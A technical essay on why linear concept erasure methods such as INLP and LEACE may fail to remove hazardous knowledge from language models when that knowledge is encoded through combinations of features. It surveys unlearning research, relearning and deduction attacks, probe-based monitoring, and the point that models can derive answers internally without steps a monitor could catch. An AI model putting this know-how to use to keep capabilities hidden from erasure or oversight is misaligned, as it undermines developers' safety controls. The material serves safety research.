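# Limits of linear concept erasure when knowledge is encoded through feature interactions

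## Concepts, knowledge and erasure in a language model

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing a neural network's internal state so that no linear classifier, a simple model that decides using a weighted sum of its inputs, can detect a chosen piece of information, such as the gender of the person a text describes. The best-known methods are nullspace projection and least-squares concept erasure. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, and *LEACE* (2023) introduced the second. Both delete directions from the vector space in which a network represents its input. Researchers developed them to make classifiers fairer and to better understand how language models work internally.

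Language models pose a harder erasure problem. They learn some knowledge from their training text that could help a person build a weapon or attack a power grid, and developers want to remove it without damaging the rest of what the model knows. Deleting a direction is appealing because it takes little compute and its effect can be proven. But much dangerous knowledge consists of pieces that are harmless individually and dangerous only in combination. It is therefore unclear whether deleting a direction would remove the danger.

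### Activations, features and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs new tokens one at a time. It processes the tokens through a series of layers, a dozen in a small model and many more in a large one. At each layer, the model computes a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers for every token. This list, called an activation, is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

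Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer turns the activations it receives into the ones it passes on. Activations change with every input and only the weights persist, so whatever the model has learned about the world must be in the weights. This knowledge appears in the activations only when an input is relevant to it.

A feature is a property of the input that someone can read from an activation, such as whether the text is in French or a noun is plural. Some features lie along a single direction. The classic example, retold in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026), comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so one direction seems to carry gender for both pairs. To read a linear feature, one projects the activation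 onto its direction by multiplying each entry by a fixed number and adding the results, then looks at the size of the total.

How many features are represented linearly is an open question. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all of them are, and Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. The weak version holds only that some are, which is true and hard to refute. Even the evidence from word vectors is mixed. One well-known set of vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey concludes that "this feature is linear" has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) adds a distinction that matters for erasure, between representing a feature linearly and making it linearly readable. These are separate assumptions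 because the direction along which a model represents "cat" can differ from the direction a reader should use to recover it.

Researchers usually test what information a model's activations contain with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. A linear probe learns one vector *w* and scores an activation *x* as *w · x* plus a constant. A nonlinear probe first passes the activation through a small neural network. Probes can also monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that monitor requests to Google's model for cyberattacks, which takes little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that kind of probe can use, but a failed one doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different probe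 might have found it.

### Three things people call erasure

Researchers use "erasing a concept" for at least three operations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One goal of erasure is to stop a classifier from recovering a label, such as a job applicant's gender, from the activations. Ravfogel and colleagues had hiring and loan decisions in mind, as well as milder cases, such as judging how formal a text is without regard to its topic. *LEACE* reports two applications: reducing gender bias in the representations of an older language model, and removing part-of-speech information to see how far a model relied on it. Neither LEACE nor nullspace projection changes the model's weights, and neither is guaranteed to work against nonlinear classifiers. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of nullspace projection to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy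 at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time. They expected this because they had set out to block only linear classifiers.

Suppressing an answer is another operation. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) classify the methods as training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of particular outputs, scrambling the activations on particular subjects, overwriting one answer with another, or putting a filter around the whole system. All of these can be worth doing, but a model can stop producing an answer while the weights that would produce it remain largely unchanged.

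Hazardous knowledge calls for removing facts from a model's weights. Yoon and colleagues give the strictest definition of success. A procedure has unlearned *F*, a precisely specified part of the training set *D*, if the models it produces are indistinguishable, up to a stated tolerance, from models retrained from scratch on *D* without *F*. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for this. Most of the literature on hazardous knowledge uses it more loosely, for changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge while keeping the rest, because nobody can list the exact documents that taught a model how to make a bomb. Whether to target only the step-by-step instructions or a wide area of chemistry as well is a policy decision.

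Other definitions are based on what the model writes. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an erased model should produce fluent text that the original model would not classify as showing expertise in the subject. For example, it should write about bioweapons as a novice would. The paper also probes the model's inner layers for remaining traces of the knowledge, which a purely behavioural definition would not require.

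Linear erasure is used to hide labels. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cited it as a way to erase gender, and noted that nobody had shown that such methods eliminate the scientific knowledge that enables misuse.

An experiment in *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) shows how much the three operations can differ. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then built comparison models known either to lack or to retain these facts. Some had never seen the facts. Others had learned them, and Kaleem then trained only their upper layers to withhold them, freezing the lower layers so that the facts stayed in the model. The models' answers barely distinguished the two groups, with separation scores of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes at the last layer separated them well, scoring 0.81 to 0.89.

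The results so far favor probes. Kaleem then tested two standard unlearning methods on the larger model. After unlearning, probes recovered the right city only 10% to 17% of the time, compared with 10% for a model never trained on these people, so by that measure the facts were gone. Yet under further training (relearning), the unlearned models picked the facts up again much faster than the never-taught model learned them. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the facts were single words. Still, the result shows that a fact can remain in the weights even when the model doesn't state it and a linear probe can't recover it.

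### Information that lies in a combination

In conjunctive encoding, information depends on several features together and cannot be read from any one of them alone. Suppose each text in a collection mentions either January or July and a town well north or well south of the equator, with all four pairings equally common. A reader who knows only the month cannot tell whether it is summer in the text, since half the towns paired with each month are in winter. Knowing only the hemisphere does not help either, but a reader who knows both can tell. The season is an extreme case because neither feature alone gives any information about it. When a label requires two properties to be present at once, the presence of either one makes the label more likely, so a reader who sees only one property can do a little better than guess.

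The phrase can refer to three different situations inside a model, and a method that deals with one may do nothing about another.

The month and the hemisphere might both be linear features of the same activation, with "summer" a logical function of the two. The activation then contains enough information to determine the season, but "summer" has no direction of its own unless a later layer computes it and writes it along one. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of a related problem with their own method. Projection might hide gender across a dataset of people from many professions, while a classifier looking only at the nurses could still recover it from the way gender and profession are encoded in combination.

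In a **conjunctive circuit**, the model's weights combine inputs so that a unit responds only when several of them occur together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one internal unit becomes active because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it pushes the output towards a number ending in 5. The same unit was active on a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the year of publication can be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal began. Replacing this unit with the one that handles 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

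Lindsey's team observed this through an approximate copy of the model, built to be easier to interpret, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that such circuits exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. On text where the two inputs never occur together, the activations contain nothing for a probe to find.

A model may be able to deduce an answer it does not store from facts it does. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an invented family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. If unlearning removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but leaves the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, the removed fact still follows under the rules of the invented world. They call a fact deeply unlearned only when it cannot be deduced from the facts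 that remain. In symbols, if *K* is the set of facts the model held, *U* the set that unlearning removed, and *R* the rules of inference, then the fact *k* must lie outside Ω(*K* ∖ *U*, *R*), the set of everything that follows from what is left. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, and the methods either left the target fact deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts while removing one.

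That work, from 2024, used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the problem persists in larger ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still recall that both are children of Arthur and Molly, from which the deleted fact follows. With one unlearning method on the 31-billion-parameter model, the score for breaking such chains was 0.387 out of 1 when only the target facts were deleted, and 0.999 when every supporting fact was deleted as well. However, the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answers stayed the same fell from 0.926 to 0.196.

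A model can carry out the derivation internally, without writing out steps that a monitor could catch. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin", and its inner layers represented Texas before it produced that answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with California's, the output changed to "Sacramento".

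A linear eraser faces a different difficulty in each situation. A combined label is in the activation that the eraser edits, but in a form that a nonlinear probe may detect and a linear probe cannot. With a conjunctive circuit, the eraser can at best delete the circuit's output, and the circuit stays in the weights. When the model derives an answer from premises, those premises may be facts that nobody would want to delete, such as which state Dallas is in.

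### Who might try to recover the knowledge

How much leftover information matters depends on who is looking for it and what access they have. Most people can only prompt a model, and the developer controls everything that happens between the prompt and the answer. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning with this setting in mind, since a user who tricks a model past its refusals gains little if the model lacks the knowledge it was refusing to share. They also noted that some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives outsiders more access than prompts alone. But even a user limited to prompts can ask for the retained facts one by one and combine them without the model, as the adversary described by Wu and colleagues does. No edit to the model can prevent this as long as the facts stay available.

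Someone with access to a model's activations, in practice the developer, an auditor or a researcher, can train probes on them. The guarantee of linear erasure applies only if those probes are linear.

A person with the full weights can do all of this and also run the model without any edit applied outside the weights, inspect every layer, or resume training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one has this access. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning methods by the attackers they withstand. It puts behavioural suppression at the lowest level and still considers true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker with the weights, an open challenge. Many people have access to weights, and the models they can download are not far behind the leading closed ones. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (November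 2025) put the lag at less than a year.

Studies of hazardous knowledge mostly measure results with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. To avoid publishing truly dangerous information, the benchmark covers knowledge that leads to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Yoon and colleagues class WMDP as a test of suppressed capability because it doesn't compare the model with a retrained one.

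In WMDP, Li and colleagues also reason that because a cyberweapon needs several components, removing knowledge of those components should reduce the hazard. They concede that a high score does not prove a model unsafe, because the model may lack the reasoning to assemble what it knows into a working sequence of steps. This was easier to rely on in 2024, when models reasoned much less well. The score also measures only knowledge of the components, so it doesn't show what a model, or a person using it, could do by combining the knowledge that remains after removal.

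## How linear erasers work and what they guarantee

A linear eraser uses a set of labeled activations to calculate one fixed edit. The label might be whether the text is about virology. The edit can be applied to any later activation without its label. Methods differ in how they choose the directions to delete and in what can be proved about the result.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) begins by training a linear classifier to predict the label. When the label has two values, this gives a single vector *w*, and INLP subtracts from every activation *x* its component along *w*:

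*x′* = *x* − (*w · x* / *w · w*) *w*

Now *w · x′* is zero for every activation, so the classifier gives every input the same score. The vectors whose dot product with *w* is zero make up its nullspace, which gives the method its name. Ravfogel and colleagues chose this projection because it moves each activation to the nearest point in the nullspace.

One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier trained on the projected activations can usually still predict the label from other directions. INLP therefore removes the new classifier's direction too, and repeats the process until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so with a two-valued label each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender in word vectors occupied dozens to hundreds of these directions, far more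 than the single "he minus she" direction people might pick by hand.

INLP can remove many more dimensions than necessary. *LEACE* reports a test on BERT, an older language model, in which the concept to erase was a word's part of speech, with 18 possible tags. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tag better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE erased the same information by removing 17 dimensions.

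INLP removes more directions than necessary because the direction that best predicts a label is usually not the direction along which the label shifts the activations. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression. If the rows of a matrix *X* are the activations and a vector *y* holds the labels, the best predictor is (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*, and INLP removes that direction first. Removing *X*ᵀ*y*, the covariance between activations and label, would have left the regression with no information about the label. The two directions differ whenever the features are correlated with one another.

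The choice of classifier can make this worse. The original experiments on word vectors used a support vector machine, which sets its boundary mainly from the points closest to it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) shows that the two groups can remain well separated after such a projection, and recommends calculating the direction from all the points.

A classifier may also rely on features that are only correlated with the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider a model that predicts a person's profession, which is correlated with gender. Even if the gender features alone predict gender perfectly, a classifier trained to separate the gender groups by the widest margin will give some weight to profession features when that widens the margin. INLP's first projection then mixes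 the two kinds of feature, and later rounds cannot undo this. In their experiments, INLP removed more of the useful features as the correlation rose, until the main classifier did no better than random guessing. The same problem can arise with hazardous knowledge, since texts about dangerous pathogens are also about ordinary biology.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proposed R-LACE as a remedy. It treats erasure as a game in which a linear predictor is trained to predict the label, while a projection limited to a fixed number of dimensions is trained to make even the best linear prediction as poor as possible. Projection matrices are hard to optimize over because a mixture of two of them is generally not a projection, so R-LACE searches over the mixtures as well. On biographies encoded by BERT, linear classifiers trained after R-LACE predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing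 the majority gender. But R-LACE requires repeated training, which LEACE later replaced with a formula.

### Why equal means are enough

LEACE rests on a result about what linear classifiers can detect. Let *X* be the activation and *Z* the label, both varying from input to input. A linear predictor computes scores *b* + *AX*, and a loss function penalizes scores that fit the true label badly. The result covers every loss that is convex in the scores, meaning that its graph curves upwards or is straight, and the usual training losses are of this kind. *LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent:

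- No linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best predictor that ignores the activation, whatever the convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
- Every class has the same mean activation, so E[*X* | *Z* = *i*] = E[*X*] for every class *i*.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

The proof that equal means suffice takes a few lines. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied to the loss *L* within class *i*, it gives

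E[*L*(*b* + *AX*, *i*) | *Z* = *i*] ≥ *L*(*b* + *A* E[*X* | *Z* = *i*], *i*) = *L*(*b* + *A* E[*X*], *i*)

where the last step uses the assumption that class *i* has the same mean as everything else. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every input the same score, *b* + *A* E[*X*]. Averaging over the classes, the linear predictor does no better than this constant one, and so no better than the best constant.

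The converse is easiest to see for a label *Z* that is 0 or 1 and the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. The best constant predictor always outputs *p*, the share of inputs labelled 1. For this predictor, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is E[(*p* − *Z*)*X*], which equals −Cov(*X*, *Z*). If the covariance isn't zero, some small change in the weights lowers the loss, so the constant isn't the best linear predictor. The covariance of a coordinate with membership in a class is the probability of the class times the difference between the class's mean and the overall mean, so it is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

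This means that comparing class averages can replace testing every possible linear classifier. Linear guardedness is a weak condition, however, because two classes with the same mean can still differ in spread, shape, or how their coordinates vary together.

### Erasing with the smallest change

An affine eraser multiplies the activation by a matrix *M* and adds a constant. The covariance between the edited activation and the label is *M*Σ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the original activation and the label. The eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when *M*Σ_XZ = 0. For a two-valued label, this requires removing one direction, the difference between the two class means. For *k* classes, it requires removing at most *k* − 1 directions, which is why 17 dimensions were enough for 18 parts of speech.

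This condition fixes the direction that *M* must flatten but not where the activations land afterwards. LEACE uses the remaining freedom to make the mean squared change as small as possible. The solution is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*X*])

Here *W* is a whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. It transforms the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of *W*Σ_XZ, which keeps the part of the whitened activation that is correlated with the label. The pseudoinverse *W*⁺ reverses the whitening and works even when some directions have no variance. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

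Whitening matters because features are usually correlated. Earlier methods used an orthogonal projection because it moves each point to the nearest point on a given surface, but LEACE can also choose the surface. If the surviving features partly predict the deleted component, LEACE can restore the predictable part without revealing the label. Whitening removes these correlations, so an orthogonal projection is the best choice in whitened space. Unwhitening makes the projection oblique in the original space, meaning that it moves points to the surface at a slant rather than at a right angle.

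The method succeeds in a small example adapted from *LEACE*. Suppose we have French and English texts about chemistry and history, with all four pairings equally common. Let *x*₁ be 1 for French and −1 for English, let *z* be 1 for chemistry and −1 for history, and let each activation be (*x*₁, *x*₁ + *z*). The topic is a linear feature because subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives *z* exactly. The mean activation is (0, 1) for chemistry and (0, −1) for history, so an eraser must map points that differ only in the second coordinate to the same point.

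| Text | Activation | Whitened | Whitened, after projection | LEACE result | Orthogonal projection | INLP, round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French chemistry | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| French history | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| English chemistry | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
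| English history | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

After LEACE, texts in the same language have the same activation whatever their topic, so no classifier, even a nonlinear one, could recover the topic. A classifier can still recover the language perfectly. The orthogonal projection also hides the topic, but its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. The difference comes from the second coordinate, which averages 1 for French texts and −1 for English ones. The orthogonal projection sets this coordinate to zero for every text, while LEACE sets it to the average for the text's language.

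INLP does badly on the same four points because it erases the language along with the topic. Its first classifier finds the perfect predictor, *x*₂ − *x*₁, and projecting that out leaves the points on a diagonal line. Chemistry texts are still higher on the line on average, and a classifier that labels every point above (−1, −1) as chemistry gets three of the four right. A second round then removes the one remaining dimension.

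The advantage was smaller on real activations, but still clear. *LEACE* compared the methods at removing gender from BERT's encodings of short biographies. Only LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier to chance with a small edit, although R-LACE came close. LEACE also ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

A related edit is common in steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. To remove a concept, practitioners take the difference between the mean activations with and without it, scale that vector to length one, and subtract each activation's component along it. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations, so whitening changes nothing.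 When the activations are correlated, the edit still equalizes the class means but changes the activations more than necessary. This edit is the orthogonal projection in the example above.

### Erasing at every layer

An edit at one layer guarantees nothing about what later layers compute. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase one numerical property of galaxies after a model's first block of layers. A linear probe had explained 90.3% of the variation in that property, and after the edit a retrained probe explained essentially none. The edit also reduced the explained share of variation in a second property, redshift, by 0.105 at that point. By the end of the encoder the reduction was only 0.054, so later layers had recovered about half of the loss. Part of the reason may be that the eraser was fitted to the average of each input's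 token activations, which leaves the individual tokens unconstrained. Because the experiment tracked redshift through the later layers rather than the erased property, it suggests but doesn't prove that erased information can return.

*LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. Scrubbing fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, then fits the next eraser to the activations that the second layer produces from the edited input, and so on through the network. The erasers can't all be fitted to the unedited model because each edit changes the activations in later layers. INLP removes too much to be used this way, and applying it to several layers reduces a language model's output to gibberish.

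LEACE also needed an adjustment because its oblique projection can lengthen activations. In some models, activations grew from layer to layer until the output was no longer a valid number. Whenever the projection would increase total variance, scrubbing blends it with an orthogonal projection, and the blend still equalizes the class means.

Interpretability researchers have often found it useful to describe deep, nonlinear networks as storing features along directions, which is the reason to expect a linear method to work in them. If a network stores a concept this way, deleting those directions deletes what later layers would use. *LEACE* takes this as a sign that nonlinear methods may not be necessary, but adds that scrubbing still needs much more validation.

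The main test removed part of speech from seven language models of 160 million to 30 billion parameters. Prediction error, in bits per byte of text, rose from 0.62 to 1.96 in the largest model and from 0.62 to 3.20 in one with 12 billion parameters. The second result is worse than predicting each token by its overall frequency, which gives 2.66. Deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so these models clearly depended on linear information about part of speech. The test does not show that they lost all information about it, because a model can get much worse at prediction while still holding a nonlinear copy. Hazardous knowledge is also far narrower than part of speech, which is a property of every word, and *LEACE* lists experiments on narrower concepts as future work.

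### What the guarantee leaves out

Linear guardedness covers only linear predictors, and even for them "no better than a constant guess" refers to convex losses, which don't include accuracy. Suppose that after erasure some linear score is −1 for three quarters of the class A inputs and 3 for the rest, while for class B it is 1 for three quarters and −3 for the rest. Both classes average zero, as guardedness requires, but labelling every positive score B and every negative score A is right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a positive example above a negative one (0.5 is chance). An ordinary probe wouldn't find such a score, because when trained to its optimum on the data used to fit the eraser, it gives every input the same output and gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

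The guarantee also holds only for the label and the data used to fit the eraser. If the labels mark texts about virology, the edit equalizes the mean representations of virology texts and other texts, but an unlabelled concept may remain as easy to detect as before. Means that are equal over the whole dataset can also still differ within parts of it, as in the earlier example of the nurses.

New data brings a further error, because the eraser has to estimate the class means from a sample. It deletes the estimated difference between them, which points slightly away from the true one, and a little of the true difference survives. He and colleagues approximate the size of the remainder. Let *d* be the number of coordinates in an activation, *n* the number of inputs in the sample and *p* the share that have the concept. In whitened space each coordinate of the estimate has an error variance of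 about 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)). The eraser removes one direction and the errors in the other *d* − 1 remain, so the squared gap between the class means on new data is about

(*d* − 1) / (*np*(1 − *p*))

The size of the gap left after erasure doesn't depend on how strong the concept was originally, provided it was strong relative to the estimation error. The number of coordinates and the number of inputs also determine the AUROC that a linear score pointing exactly along this gap would reach if both classes were normally distributed. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 inputs split evenly between the classes, the AUROC would be 0.65. A million inputs would lower it to 0.52. With 4,096 coordinates, a common width for larger language models, and 10,000 inputs, it would be 0.82. A real attacker would do worse, because they would have to estimate the gap's direction from their own data.

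The error is larger when labels are rare. He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, using a variant of LEACE that equalizes the means separately for images with and without a collapsed lung. A linear attacker then tried to detect chest tubes. On images without a collapsed lung, the attacker's AUROC was 0.651 with an eraser fitted to other patients, and 0.502 with one fitted to the images under attack. Only 170 of the 16,041 images in that group showed a tube. Anyone trying to erase hazardous knowledge is likely to have the same problem, with plenty of ordinary text but few hazardous examples.

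Information can also escape through a classifier that looks linear. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) study classifiers trained for another task on erased activations. They prove that the predictions of a classifier with two possible answers reveal no more about the erased concept than the activations did, at least for simplified classifiers that output only two possible probabilities.

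The proof fails when there are more than two answers. A multiclass classifier computes a linear score for each answer, and a linear predictor cannot recover the concept from these scores. But the classifier then picks the answer with the highest score, which is not a linear operation. For example, suppose a plane has one cluster of activations in each quadrant, with the concept present in two opposite quadrants and absent from the other two. The class means coincide, so the concept is linearly guarded. A classifier with four answers and the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) can still identify the quadrant, which determines whether the concept is present.

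*Log-linear Guardedness* tests this on BERT's encodings of biographies after R-LACE had removed gender. One classifier was trained to sort the biographies into a fixed number of categories that would reveal gender, and a second tried to recover gender from the category alone. With four to eight categories, the second classifier recovered almost all the information about gender. This result shows what a determined adversary could do. Classifiers trained in the normal way to tell two professions apart leaked much less information about gender.

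Training a classifier in the ordinary way to choose among many answers may still bring back some of the erased concept. In *LEACE*'s profession test, a classifier trained before the erasure recognized professions at different rates for men and women, with a typical gap of 0.198. Erasing gender cut the gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. Possible causes include the choice among many answers and information about gender that survived within individual professions.

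The last layer of a language model is this kind of classifier. It computes a linear score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell identify a mistake in earlier work, which had argued that this layer could not recover an erased concept because it is linear.

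## Why a combination of features survives linear erasure

LEACE gives every class the same mean activation. If a concept only shifts activations along one direction, equalizing the means removes all information about it, as with the French and English texts. But a label that depends on two features together can change how those features vary together while moving the mean only a little, or not at all. Three examples small enough to check by hand show how much information can survive. In each, *a* and *b* are harmless features of an input, and the label marks a particular combination of them.

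### When the class means are already equal

Suppose two features, *a* and *b*, are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The activation is (*a*, *b*) and the label is the product *ab*. The label is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ, which makes it their exclusive-or (XOR). Working out the season from the month and the hemisphere has the same form.

The inputs with label +1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those with label −1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so, as in the earlier example of four clusters, the activations are already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves them unchanged. INLP also leaves them unchanged, because a logistic classifier trained on these four points learns weights of zero, leaving no direction to remove. Multiplying the two coordinates still gives the correct label for every input.

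Here too, a linear score with a well-chosen threshold beats guessing. Predicting +1 whenever *a* + *b* is greater than 1 is correct on three of the four points. AUROC does not reflect this, because it is exactly 0.5 for every linear score on these points.

The label also becomes linear once one feature is known. Among inputs with *b* = +1, for example, the label is *a*. He et al. give a stronger version, in which the published number is the XOR of a private bit and a second bit. No method can extract any information about the private bit from that number alone, but anyone who knows the second bit can work it out. This matters for hazardous knowledge because a person questioning a model may already know one of the features.

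Perfect cancellation requires the two points within each class to be equally common, which will rarely be true of real data. Hazardous knowledge is also more likely to resemble a conjunction, where the danger arises only when both ingredients are present. In that case the class means differ, and LEACE can remove that difference.

### A conjunction in two dimensions

Now let *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, again independently and with equal probability, and call an input dangerous only when both are 1. A quarter of inputs are dangerous. Before erasure, a linear classifier finds all of them, because *a* + *b* is 2 for dangerous inputs and at most 1 for the others.

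The mean activation is (1, 1) for dangerous inputs and (1/3, 1/3) for safe ones, so the means differ along the direction (1, 1). The two features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so LEACE is the orthogonal projection that removes this direction. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay where they are, while (1, 1) and (0, 0) both move to (1/2, 1/2).

No later computation can separate the merged inputs. Half of all inputs now sit at the merged point, and half of those are dangerous. A classifier that calls only the merged point dangerous is right 75% of the time, and so is one that calls everything safe. No classifier can do better, so someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the erasure was complete, even after testing a nonlinear probe.

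The conclusion would be wrong, because a reader can still tell for certain that the inputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are safe. These make up half of all inputs, and ruling them out doubles the chance of danger for the rest, from a quarter to a half. The score −|*a* − *b*| is 0 at the merged point and −1 elsewhere, so a dangerous input outranks two of the three safe cases and ties with the third. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

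Entropy can measure how much information about the label survives erasure. The label's entropy is 0.811 bits, that of an event with probability 1/4. After erasure, the remaining uncertainty about the label is one bit at the merged point and zero at the other two, or 0.5 bits on average. The activation therefore still provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the label, about 38% of the original.

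When *a* is known to be 1, a linear classifier can perfectly separate the dangerous inputs, at (1/2, 1/2), from the safe ones, at (1, 0). He and colleagues prove that, in general, LEACE removes the linear signal within a group only if the label shifts that group's activations along the direction LEACE deletes. In this example, the shift is along *b*, but LEACE deletes (1, 1). They also tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and information about the erased attribute remained within groups in every model.

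### A conjunction with its own direction

Networks can also give a combination of features its own direction. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise conjunctions of 100 input bits. The networks had one layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With three bits on at a time, 1,000 units were enough to read each conjunction, with some error, as a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Every unit contributed to every conjunction, so no conjunction had a single unit that could be deleted to remove it.

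To see what LEACE does in such a case, add a third coordinate *c* that is 1 when *a* and *b* are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Since *c* is the label itself, LEACE subtracts from each coordinate whatever a linear regression on *c* would predict beyond the average. The covariance of *a* with *c* is 1/8 and the variance of *c* is 3/16, so the regression slope is 2/3, and the same holds for *b*. The edited coordinates are

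*a′* = *a* − (2/3)(*c* − 1/4),  *b′* = *b* − (2/3)(*c* − 1/4),  *c′* = 1/4

| Input | Before (*a*, *b*, *c*) | After LEACE | ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) before | The same unit after | Smaller of *a′* and *b′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | (1/6, 1/6, 1/4) | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| *a* only | (1, 0, 0) | (7/6, 1/6, 1/4) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| *b* only | (0, 1, 0) | (1/6, 7/6, 1/4) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
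| Both (dangerous) | (1, 1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/4) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The third coordinate is now constant. In the other two, the three safe cases are the corners of a triangle and the dangerous case is at its centroid. A straight line cannot separate the centroid from all three corners, so no linear classifier beats the 75% accuracy of labeling every case safe. A linear probe trained to its optimum gives all four cases the same score, though a hand-picked score, such as *a′* alone, still reaches an AUROC of 2/3.

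A nonlinear classifier can identify the dangerous case every time, because the smaller of *a′* and *b′* is 1/2 when both ingredients are present and 1/6 otherwise, so all 0.811 bits of information survive. In two dimensions, LEACE destroyed most of the information by forcing two points together, but a third dimension lets the four points stay separate. Real activations have far more dimensions, and LEACE removes only one of them here. Points are therefore likely to merge exactly only in rare cases, and the third example is probably the best guide to what happens in a language model.

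### The old circuit and a new reader

The table also includes a detector that a later layer of the model might already have, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 on dangerous inputs and 0 on all others. After LEACE, it gives 0 on dangerous inputs and 1/3 on inputs with just one ingredient. Anything that reads *c* directly gets the same value on every input. A developer watching the model's behaviour might notice some odd responses to harmless inputs, but the capability would otherwise appear to be gone.

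LEACE has disabled the model's existing circuits for using the conjunction, but the information remains, and a new circuit could use it. Linear erasure doesn't guarantee that this information is removed.

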